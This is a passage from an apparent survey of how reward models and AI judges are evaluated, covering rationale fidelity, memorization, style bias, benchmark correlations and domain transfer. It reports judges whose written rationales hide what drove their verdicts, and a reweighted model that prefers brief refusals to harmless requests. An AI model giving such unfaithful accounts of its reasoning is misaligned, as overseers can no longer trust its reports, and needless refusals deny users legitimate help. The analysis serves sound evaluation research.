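Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference rationales and judges whether other models' rationales match them. It also has the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three benchmarks (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%), but this result means little because a model is likely to agree with itself. On PPE, it agreed with voters only 62.7% of the time, less often than RRM-32B did.

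For RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had the same outside judge, the references are a bigger concern than self-agreement. RewardBench 2 and PPE contain labels but no reasons, so Gemini was told which answer had won and had to explain why. Its instructions were to put accuracy and instruction following first, and to fall back on tone or formatting if it found no important difference. If a PPE voter chose an answer because it was longer, a rationale that mentions length gives the voter's real reason, but Gemini may mark it as spurious. Where the label is wrong, Gemini has to justify the wrong choice.

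HelpSteer3 avoids some of this because Gemini worked from the comments of three human annotators. Lai and colleagues also had people repeat Gemini's check on 53 HelpSteer3 rationales from Qwen3-14B. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases it found with the share of its findings that were right, was 0.90. But the sample is small, and a checker that passed every rationale would score about 0.75 if 60% of them deserved to pass. The people also checked whether the rationales matched Gemini's reference, not whether the reference was right.

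Gemini's check could also be too lenient. *C2-Faith* (2026) removed steps from chains of reasoning and found that language-model judges consistently overestimated how complete the remaining chains were. If Gemini does the same with rationales, the true rates of spurious correctness are higher than reported.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, ran a separate test comparing models' reasons with those people had written. They had GPT-5 break annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 examples into three to seven specific points each. Each model being tested listed its five main reasons, and another model matched these one-to-one with the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human points, averaged over the examples.

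In one example, a user wants ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the annotators preferred. The annotators noted that the other answer left out the product's name and broke the limit, and o3 found both problems. o3-mini praised the winner for its emojis and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking the length of either answer. o3 matched three of the annotators' four points, and o3-mini matched none. Across the test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

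The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A single annotator would probably also score well below 1, because each list merges the comments of several annotators. The differences between models are more informative than their absolute scores, and they hardly depend on which model does the matching, since scores from two matching models were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983).

Wang and colleagues also found that training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its rationales worse. Their consistency with the human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas rewarding rationales and verdicts together raised it to 0.37. Under verdict-only training, the share of rationales that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Both versions of the model matched the training labels about equally well. The policy trained with the version rewarded for both scored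 higher on creative writing in Arena-Hard v2, a test of chatbot answers (69.1 against 62.0). Its lead on hard general prompts (21.2 against 19.1) was within the margin of error.

Later work tries to make rationales harder to fake. *RightDiff* (2026) reports that judges trained only on verdicts invent plausible criteria for choices they based on length or formatting. Its method rewards a judge for naming the right differences between two answers, but limits how many it can name, because a judge could otherwise list dozens and include the right ones by chance. *Judging the Justification* (2026) grades rationales without a reference, checking whether each one is sound, covers the important points and supports the verdict. This avoids treating one model's reasons as the correct ones, although the result still depends on the grader.

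### Whether the rationale drove the verdict

A written rationale may not describe what produced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of answers with an irrelevant label on each, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the more recent date, but its rationales never mentioned dates. On creative writing, the effect for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and its rationales never mentioned dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its rationales on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

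These are older models, and each test used only 100 pairs. But Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a similar problem when judges scored 1,000 summaries. The judges' explanations adapted to irrelevant labels, though much less when the judges had to write down their evidence before scoring and could not change it.

A reward model's rationale can therefore make its fidelity score too high or too low. The score is too high if the model chooses an answer because of its bullet points but writes about the answer's empathy, and too low if the model responds to the empathy but writes about the bullet points.

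The policy results from R-Align give some reason to think that rationales and verdicts are connected. During training, a policy receives only the verdict, +1 or −1, not the rationale. If the R-Align policies really are better, training on rationales must have changed some of the verdicts on the answers those policies wrote, not just the wording of the rationales. It may have changed those verdicts in some way that didn't depend on the written reasons.

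### What scalar reward models memorize

Scalar reward models write no rationale. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied them by asking which preference pairs a model gets right only after training on them. A model that has learned a general rule should do nearly as well on a pair it has never seen. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is

memorization = average P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair was in the training data − the same average when it was held out

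If a model chooses the correct answer with probability 0.90 when the pair is in its training data and 0.85 when it isn't, memorization is only the 0.05 difference, and the model has mostly generalized. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.30, memorization is 0.60. The held-out probability also shows the model's default, which in the second case is to choose the wrong answer.

Estimating both averages requires training the same reward model many times. Verhoeven and colleagues trained it on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and missing from five. They held out all of a user's pairs together, because a model could otherwise learn that person's tastes from the remaining pairs.

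The researchers used two datasets of human preferences. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs of answers from 21 chatbots, and many of the pairs compare different chatbots. The English part of Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs, all written by a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as length, tone and whether it complied with the request, and added information about the users and chatbots. They trained a small neural network to predict from these features how well the reward models would do on each pair.

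The table shows how much four groups of features contributed to those predictions on PRISM. Larger numbers mean more influence.

| Feature group | Pairs in the training data | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| How strongly the user preferred one answer | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 |

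The chatbot's identity had the most influence, although the reward models never saw its name and could only have inferred it from the writing. They favored the chatbots that users favored in general. When a user preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on that pair.

Length and compliance had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. By default, the reward models scored longer, more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked higher. They had to memorize the cases where a user chose a shorter answer or a refusal. These defaults are often reasonable, since users usually don't want a refusal, but they fail when judging intent takes more than a rule of thumb.

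The reward models also memorized pairs on which users had a strong preference, when memorizing the close calls would have been more useful. On PRISM, the training formula included preference strength, which may explain part of this, but the same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where users didn't rate how strong their preferences were. The models also did worse there on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their choice of topics. They concluded that the models had memorized a quirk of how the dataset was put together.

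Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these results are associations and don't prove that a given feature caused a given verdict. The features explained 52% of the variation in performance on held-out PRISM pairs and 38% on Community Alignment. The reward models were also weak. They had only 1 billion parameters, of which training adjusted about 2%, and reached 63% accuracy on unseen PRISM pairs and 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately trained them for three times as long as was best for accuracy, which makes memorization easier to study but probably exaggerates it.

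A check on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs gave strongly correlated results and nearly the same order of features. Many leading reward models are far larger, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the study does not establish whether models above 10 billion behave the same way.

If larger reward models rely on which chatbot wrote an answer, this would raise their scores on some benchmarks. A reward model would score high on the Chat section of the original RewardBench just by recognizing the writing of strong models, because most pairs there set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates come from the same policy, so this cue doesn't help. The PRISM reward models did worse on pairs in which one chatbot had written both answers.

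## Whether judgments survive a change of style or wording

Premise 3 is that a reward model's agreement with the labels holds for other styles, tasks and people. Style is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can rewrite an answer while keeping most of its content. In terms of measurement invariance, style is the "group", so it shouldn't affect how often a reward model of a given ability is right.

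### Reading RM-Bench's style grid

The table below arranges RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt as a grid. The cell values are invented, but their averages match what Liu, Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, on chat prompts. Each cell shows the share of prompts on which the better answer receives the higher score.

| Style of the better answer | Worse answer short | Worse answer detailed | Worse answer in Markdown |
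|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 12% | 8% |
| Detailed | 96% | 72% | 37% |
| Markdown | 98% | 85% | 74% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the better answer is the more elaborate one, and comes to 93%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, and comes to 19%. The average of all three accuracies is 61%, which doesn't show how far apart they are.

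To see how the three figures are related, suppose that the gap between the two scores is

score gap = q + b × d

where q is the part that comes from content, b is a bonus for elaborate style, and d is 1 in an easy comparison, 0 in a normal one and −1 in a hard one. The verdict is right when the gap is positive. If q is 0.5 and b is 1, the gap is 1.5 in the easy comparison, 0.5 in the normal one and −0.5 in the hard one, so the model gets only the hard one wrong. Changing b moves easy and hard accuracy in opposite directions and leaves normal accuracy alone. Normal accuracy is therefore the best guide to how well a model judges content, while hard accuracy mixes that ability with the model's taste in style.

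### Scores in 2024 and since

The table gives results for all domains together. The 2025 figures come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Reward model | Tested in | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
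| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

In 2024, 13 of the top 20 reward models, including the overall leader, scored below 50% on hard comparisons, where the correct answer is the plainer one. The leader's hard accuracy was 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code. SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the 20, but it did worse on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so it seems to have favored plainer answers. Ranking by hard accuracy alone would put SOLAR above the leader, even though the leader was seven points more accurate when the styles matched.

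The later gains look more like better judgment. Between the 2024 leader and the 8B Qwen version of Skywork V2, easy accuracy rose by 2.9 points, normal by 11.0 and hard by 23.5. If the newer model had only switched from favoring long answers to favoring short ones, its easy accuracy would have fallen and its normal accuracy would have stayed about the same. However, memorized labels could raise all three figures, so these results don't rule out contamination.

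For the best current models, the published averages imply a minimum hard accuracy. *Skill-RM* reports an average of 92.8 for the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork V2. Even if its easy and normal scores were perfect, its hard accuracy would be at least 3 × 92.8 − 200, or 78.4%. Skill-RM's own generative reward model averages 91.5 when built on Qwen3.5-27B, so its hard accuracy is at least 74.5%. The version built on the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B averages only 84.2 but scores higher on JudgeBench (85.2 against 82.1).

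### Trading one bias for another

Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons can rise a lot without any improvement in how a model judges content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 public preference pairs. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard RM-Bench comparisons. They then reweighted the pairs to raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, and retrained the model. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

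| RM-Bench comparisons | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, before | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| All domains, after | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Chat, before | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Chat, after | 65.5 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Harmless but alarming requests, before | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Harmless but alarming requests, after | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |

Across all domains, the model gained 14.2 points on hard comparisons and lost 14.0 on easy ones. In chat, its average rose from 64.5 to 68.6, but its accuracy on responses with matched styles rose by only 1.1 points. So reducing a bias can raise a benchmark average even when the model barely improves at judging which content is right.

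Style probably still affected many verdicts after the change, even though easy and hard accuracy in chat were almost equal. Both were more than eight points below normal accuracy, which suggests that style favored the longer answer on some prompts and the shorter one on others, and that these effects canceled out between easy and hard accuracy.

On harmless requests that sound alarming, the bias reversed, and the model often scored a brief refusal above a full answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Setting a separate target for each domain gave a smaller gain on hard comparisons (10.2 points) and a smaller loss on easy ones (5.6). But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, since the researchers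 had used RM-Bench to set the weights.

### Style bias in the resulting policies

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether reward models with higher hard accuracy produce policies that rely less on style. They used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the policies trained against them with PPO under the same settings. They measured how far each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chat answers, fell when adjusted for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for the policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat.

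The evidence is limited because it covers only four reward models. Their hard accuracies on chat were 52.8%, 20.2%, 15.9% and 12.6%, so the trend depends heavily on the first model, which was trained on HH-RLHF. That model was also less accurate than the second when styles matched (59.7% against 67.2%). A reward model can therefore be less biased by style and still be worse at judging content.

The evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy quality on maths, code and safety tasks comes from the same four reward models. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. Those p-values imply about twelve data points, which aren't independent because they come from only four models. The researchers also used hard accuracy as the predictor for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. They did this because code answers tend to share a style, but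 choosing the measure by task made a high correlation easier to get.

### Changing the words

RM-Bench varies length and formatting. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made a wider range of changes to the original RewardBench items, 28 in all, and checked whether ten leading reward models still ranked the better answer first. The changes fall into three families:

- Controlled changes use fixed templates. One wraps the prompt and answers in quotation marks, and another adds an empty phrase such as "and true is true".
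- Naturalistic changes imitate noise in real use, such as typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back five times.
- Domain-targeted changes apply to code, maths or safety. One renames the variables in a program, and another adds a jailbreak prompt to a dangerous request.

Most of the changes affect both answers alike. Typos may make an answer worse, but if both answers have them, the ranking should stay the same.

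Accuracy fell substantially for scalar and generative models, large and small. The scalar model that scored highest on the unchanged items no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's maths items, the final result appears in a LaTeX box in every correct solution and after an "# Answer" heading in every wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original score must have come from recognizing the format.

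A drop in accuracy doesn't always show a bias. One change encodes the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and a model that can't decode it lacks information it needs to judge the answers. Missing information pushes accuracy toward 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. In many cases accuracy fell well below 50%, which means that something in the altered text made the model prefer the worse answer. The drops were usually larger for the more adversarial changes, such as adding "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one.

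Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer y with a human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimized the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

With α = 10, the paper's usual setting, a half-point gap between the scores for an answer and its paraphrase adds 2.5 to the training loss, while a half-point error in predicting the human score adds 0.25. The table compares this regularized model with one trained in the standard way.

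| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | Regularized, original items | Regularized, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The regularized model scored lower than the standard model on every section of the original benchmark, but higher on altered items in every section except Safety. Training on paraphrases also reduced the damage from changes the model had never seen. Both reward models were then used to pick the best of 64 answers and to choose answers for further training of the policy. The regularized model's outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's, despite its lower scores on the original benchmark.

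Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged those comparisons and had also written the paraphrases used in training, so the result could partly reflect its own preferences. A check that controlled more strictly for length gave similar results.

### Comparing reward models with people

A model should keep its verdict after a rewrite only if people would keep theirs too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out some of the side effects of rewriting. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three generative judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o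 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

Skew is how often a model chose the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differed from the human majority. High skew can come with low miscalibration. Models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, the strongest preference the paper highlights, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs because people usually chose the list too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

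Even the low disagreement rate for lists is only a little better than random choices with the same overall preference for lists would produce. If a model and a human majority each chose lists at random 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 19%, of the pairs. Like people, the reward models usually chose lists, but the test gives little evidence that they could recognize when people would prefer a response without one.

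The pattern was different for flattery. People chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs. The three generative judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date. With 100 pairs per feature, a disagreement rate near 40% has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

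To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the new training penalized a format that people usually liked. The average score on the original RewardBench hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the overall improvement or the worse result on lists.

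### When style is part of the request

Sensitivity to style is an error only if the person's intent stays the same and the style doesn't affect how well a response meets it. A reward model that ignored length would misjudge responses to people who asked for a summary or a full report.

RM-Bench's hard comparisons often change how useful an answer is, as well as its style. GPT-4o wrote the short versions by summarizing the detailed ones. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the detailed and Markdown wrong answers average 406 and 489. A 40-token summary of a recipe leaves out instructions the user needs. The difference is much smaller in code, where the short correct answers average 503 tokens and the wrong ones 623 and 658, and a shortened answer can still contain the whole program.

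Land and Bikel list several items where this happened:

| Request | Short answer labeled better | Longer answer labeled worse |
|---|---|---|
| How to make escargot | One sentence summarizing the recipe | A full recipe with quantities, oven temperature and baking time |
| A podcast script about streaming and the music industry | One sentence on what the script should cover | A script with dialogue, segments and audio cues |
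| A Java solution that checks whether a number is a power of three | One sentence describing a trick, with no code | A complete, correct program that calls 1,162,261,467 the 20th power of three in its explanation, when it is the 19th |

Every generative model in their panel chose the longer answer on these items. The person who wanted the Java program would probably choose it too, despite the small mistake in the explanation. Someone who only wanted to know what escargot involves might prefer the single sentence, but the person who asked how to make it probably wanted to cook it.

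The problem is concentrated in chat. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons, compared with 13% of the normal ones. If all the flagged hard labels were wrong, a perfect judge of intent would score 68% on hard chat comparisons, and a model that always preferred shorter answers could score higher. Hard chat comparisons make up one twelfth of the overall RM-Bench average, so even in this extreme case the perfect judge would lose only about 2.7 points overall.

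Comparing detailed plain text with Markdown avoids the worst of the summarizing problem, but not all of it. In the Schrödinger's cat item, the Markdown version of the correct answer describes the atom, Geiger counter, hammer and poison, but the plain version omits them. The matched pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* have a similar flaw. In its example of padding, the longer answer about exercise also recommends a duration and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so a reader could prefer it for its content.

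A fairer test would state the intent in the prompt. One prompt would ask for a one-sentence explanation of escargot and another for a recipe to cook tonight, and the judge would choose between the same two accurate answers for both. The better answer should change with the request, so a judge that always preferred the longer answer, or always the shorter one, would get half of these comparisons right.

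## Whether scores carry over to other benchmarks, tasks and languages

If a reward model has learned to judge what people want, it should also do well on tests its developers never used. Premise 3 can therefore be tested on other benchmarks, tasks and languages as well as on style. Under Campbell and Fiske's two checks, benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank models similarly, and benchmarks that measure different qualities should agree less.

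### Agreement among 56 AI benchmarks

The broadest recent use of these checks is on ordinary language model benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their builders meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias. After dropping four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with scores distorted by formatting problems, they calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

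Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often correlated only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but most did not distinguish the ability they were meant to measure from other abilities. Reasoning benchmarks, for example, correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another.

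The researchers also fitted two statistical models to individual answers for each pair of benchmarks. One gave each language model a single ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared the two on held-out answers using AUC, the probability that a statistical model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

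| Benchmarks paired | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same purpose | 0.012 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same purpose | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

In the last row, language models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of benchmark ranked them in nearly opposite orders. This matters for reward models because RewardBench's Safety section mixes both kinds of request. A reward model that favors refusals regardless of the request would gain on one kind and lose on the other, and this wouldn't be visible in the section average.

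Desai and colleagues found that the way a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers tended to correlate with one another. Once the analysis accounted for this, having the same purpose no longer predicted a higher correlation. Some benchmarks also seem to measure the wrong thing. In one item from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

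Weak agreement doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is bad, because "bias" may cover several qualities. The researchers also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge benchmarks look alike even if they measure different skills. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

### Agreement among reward-model benchmarks

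Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on five tests. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with the original RewardBench, 0.96 with RM-Bench, 0.95 with PPE's correctness half and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because three of the 17 models were trained on deliberately reversed preferences. Those three scored between 6.1 and 41.4 on RewardBench 2 and would come last on almost any benchmark.

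The table shows the correlations without them, recalculated from the published scores. The "on-policy" models come from Ai2's Tulu 3 family, as does the policy that the researchers later trained with them, and were trained on prompts similar to those used in that policy's training.

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 with PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 with PPE human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
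| All | 17 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All except the three trained on reversed preferences | 14 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Strong on-policy models | 9 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Strong on-policy models except the lowest scorer | 8 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| Off-policy models | 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Among the nine strong on-policy models, RewardBench 2 correlates well with the other tests that have checked or constructed labels, including RM-Bench (0.86) and the original RewardBench (0.90). PPE's human votes correlate less strongly with all of these tests, at only 0.15 with RM-Bench, 0.23 with RewardBench and 0.43 with PPE's own correctness half. That correctness half correlates more strongly with RewardBench 2 than with the human votes, even though the same people built both halves of PPE.

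The high correlations in the last row are consistent with this, because they mostly reflect one gap between two groups of models. Three of the five off-policy models use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as their base, and they beat the other two on both human votes and RewardBench 2. Among themselves, the three Llama models rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

Nine models are too few for firm conclusions, especially since they share base models and training data. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.85 for the correlation with human votes and from 0.48 to 0.97 for the correlation with PPE correctness. Removing the one model that scores lowest on both RewardBench 2 and the human votes changes the correlation with votes from 0.42 to −0.16. The models also differ little in how often they agree with voters, from 59.5% to 63.5% of the time.

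Sampling error is only about 0.4 points for a test with 16,038 votes, so it doesn't explain most of the small range. Voters may be rewarding something that checked labels leave out, such as tone, or they may be rewarding length and confidence. Either way, the 0.89 figure for all 17 models mainly shows that both tests can detect a broken reward model, so it is a poor guide for a developer choosing among good ones.

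Shared material also raises some of these correlations. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as the original RewardBench, so their 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence that scores carry over than it would be if the two benchmarks had been built independently.

### A sign of metric capture

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for their own. They read this as a possible sign of "metric capture". Other developers had been able to tune their models to the first version for more than a year, and any resulting gains may not have carried over to new prompts.

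INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, were 0.1 points apart on the original benchmark and 4.0 apart on its successor. The weaker correlation is consistent with metric capture but can't establish it, because it could also occur without any tuning to the benchmark. Many outside models score near the top of the original, and correlations fall when scores are bunched together. Ai2's own models covered a wider range, partly because the researchers deliberately made some of them bad.

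### Different data, different strengths

RewardBench 2's domain scores show why two models with similar averages may not suit the same job. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting points on two collections of preference pairs, Ai2's Tulu mix and an earlier one from Skywork AI. These are the best results for each combination.

| Starting model | Training data | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Average of all six domains |
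|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 | 63.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 70.5 |

Changing the training data for the Llama model moved its average score by 1.1 points, but the version with the lower average scored 12.9 points higher on Factuality and 16.1 points lower on Focus. A developer who needed a judge of factual accuracy would do better with that version. Maths scores depended more on the starting model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Maths, slightly above one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters.

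### Counseling dialogues

A task that no general benchmark includes is a harder test of transfer. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps clients notice and change unhelpful thoughts. It uses 118 cases of six sessions each, taken from textbooks, a professional association's website and a set of simulated cases. Each prompt summarizes the earlier sessions and gives the latest turns of the conversation. The counselor's reply from the case is labeled as the better answer. The answers labeled as worse come from language models instructed to include a subtle harm that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope.

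The benchmark has 6,948 pairs, plus 6,945 items in which the counselor's reply must rank above four others. Three licensed practitioners judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority choice matched the label on 96% of them. The labels are therefore far less noisy than Chatbot Arena votes.

The rankings changed a good deal. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 paper's table, came 14th of 16, behind a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same series. Some of the same reward models also appear in Plan-RewardBench, the agent benchmark from *Aligning Agents via Planning*.

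| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PRMB | Plan-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | not tested | 52.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | not tested | 69.2 |
| Ai2's Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 72.8 | 76.7 | not tested |

Scores aren't comparable across columns, because the tests differ in difficulty and in the score that guessing would earn, so the order within each column is more informative. The Llama version of Skywork V2 beats the Qwen version by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2, but trails it by 13.0 on PRMB and does no better on Plan-RewardBench. Over-optimization to familiar benchmarks would produce this pattern. So would a tendency to give lower scores to the counselors' writing style, since language models wrote every losing reply on PRMB, while counselors often wrote the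 winning one.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark, PRMB, predicts which reward models are useful in practice. Four small language models wrote 16 replies to each new counseling prompt, and each reward model picked one. The researchers then ranked the reward models by their picks' BERTScore, which measures how close a text is to a reference text in wording and meaning. The correlation with this ranking was 0.700 (p ≈ 0.036) for PRMB's ranking and 0.633 (p ≈ 0.067) for RewardBench 2's.

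The p-values imply that the comparison covered nine reward models. With nine models, swapping two that are two places apart in both rankings would close the gap between 0.633 and 0.700. The result therefore gives little reason to think PRMB predicts better than the general benchmark.

BERTScore is a bigger problem because its reference text is a counselor's reply, the same kind of text that PRMB labels as the winner. A reward model that gives high scores to counselors' writing style will do well on both PRMB and BERTScore, whether or not the replies it picks would help a client. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore is a surface-level measure and doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. Practitioners' ratings of the chosen replies would be a better outcome measure.

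### Creative writing

On most benchmarks, the worse answer contains an error or ignores the request. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead uses pairs in which both answers are sound but one is better written. Its benchmark has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores were at least a point apart.

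Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, score 73.1 and 75.8 on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25. The paper concludes that reward models mainly learn to detect errors rather than to recognize good writing.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the average. One of the four, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for maths. Its English results are identical to those of the Skywork Gemma model in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error. Leaving out both sets of English results raises the average to 54.7%. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, which is well above chance for that many pairs. The most extreme genre results also seem to be based on very few items. For example, AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is consistent with 2 right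 out of 11.

The 81.8% that the paper highlights for generative reward models is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The other two generative reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. General chat models acting as judges, some of which reason at length before answering, averaged 53.9%. Writing out a rationale is therefore not enough on its own for a high score.

In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on preferences about creative writing beat chat models without that training, but they were less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. In *RMGAP* (2026), generative reward models did much worse on writing than in the benchmark's other domains. Training on suitable preferences seems to matter more than whether the model writes out its reasoning.

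### Law and science

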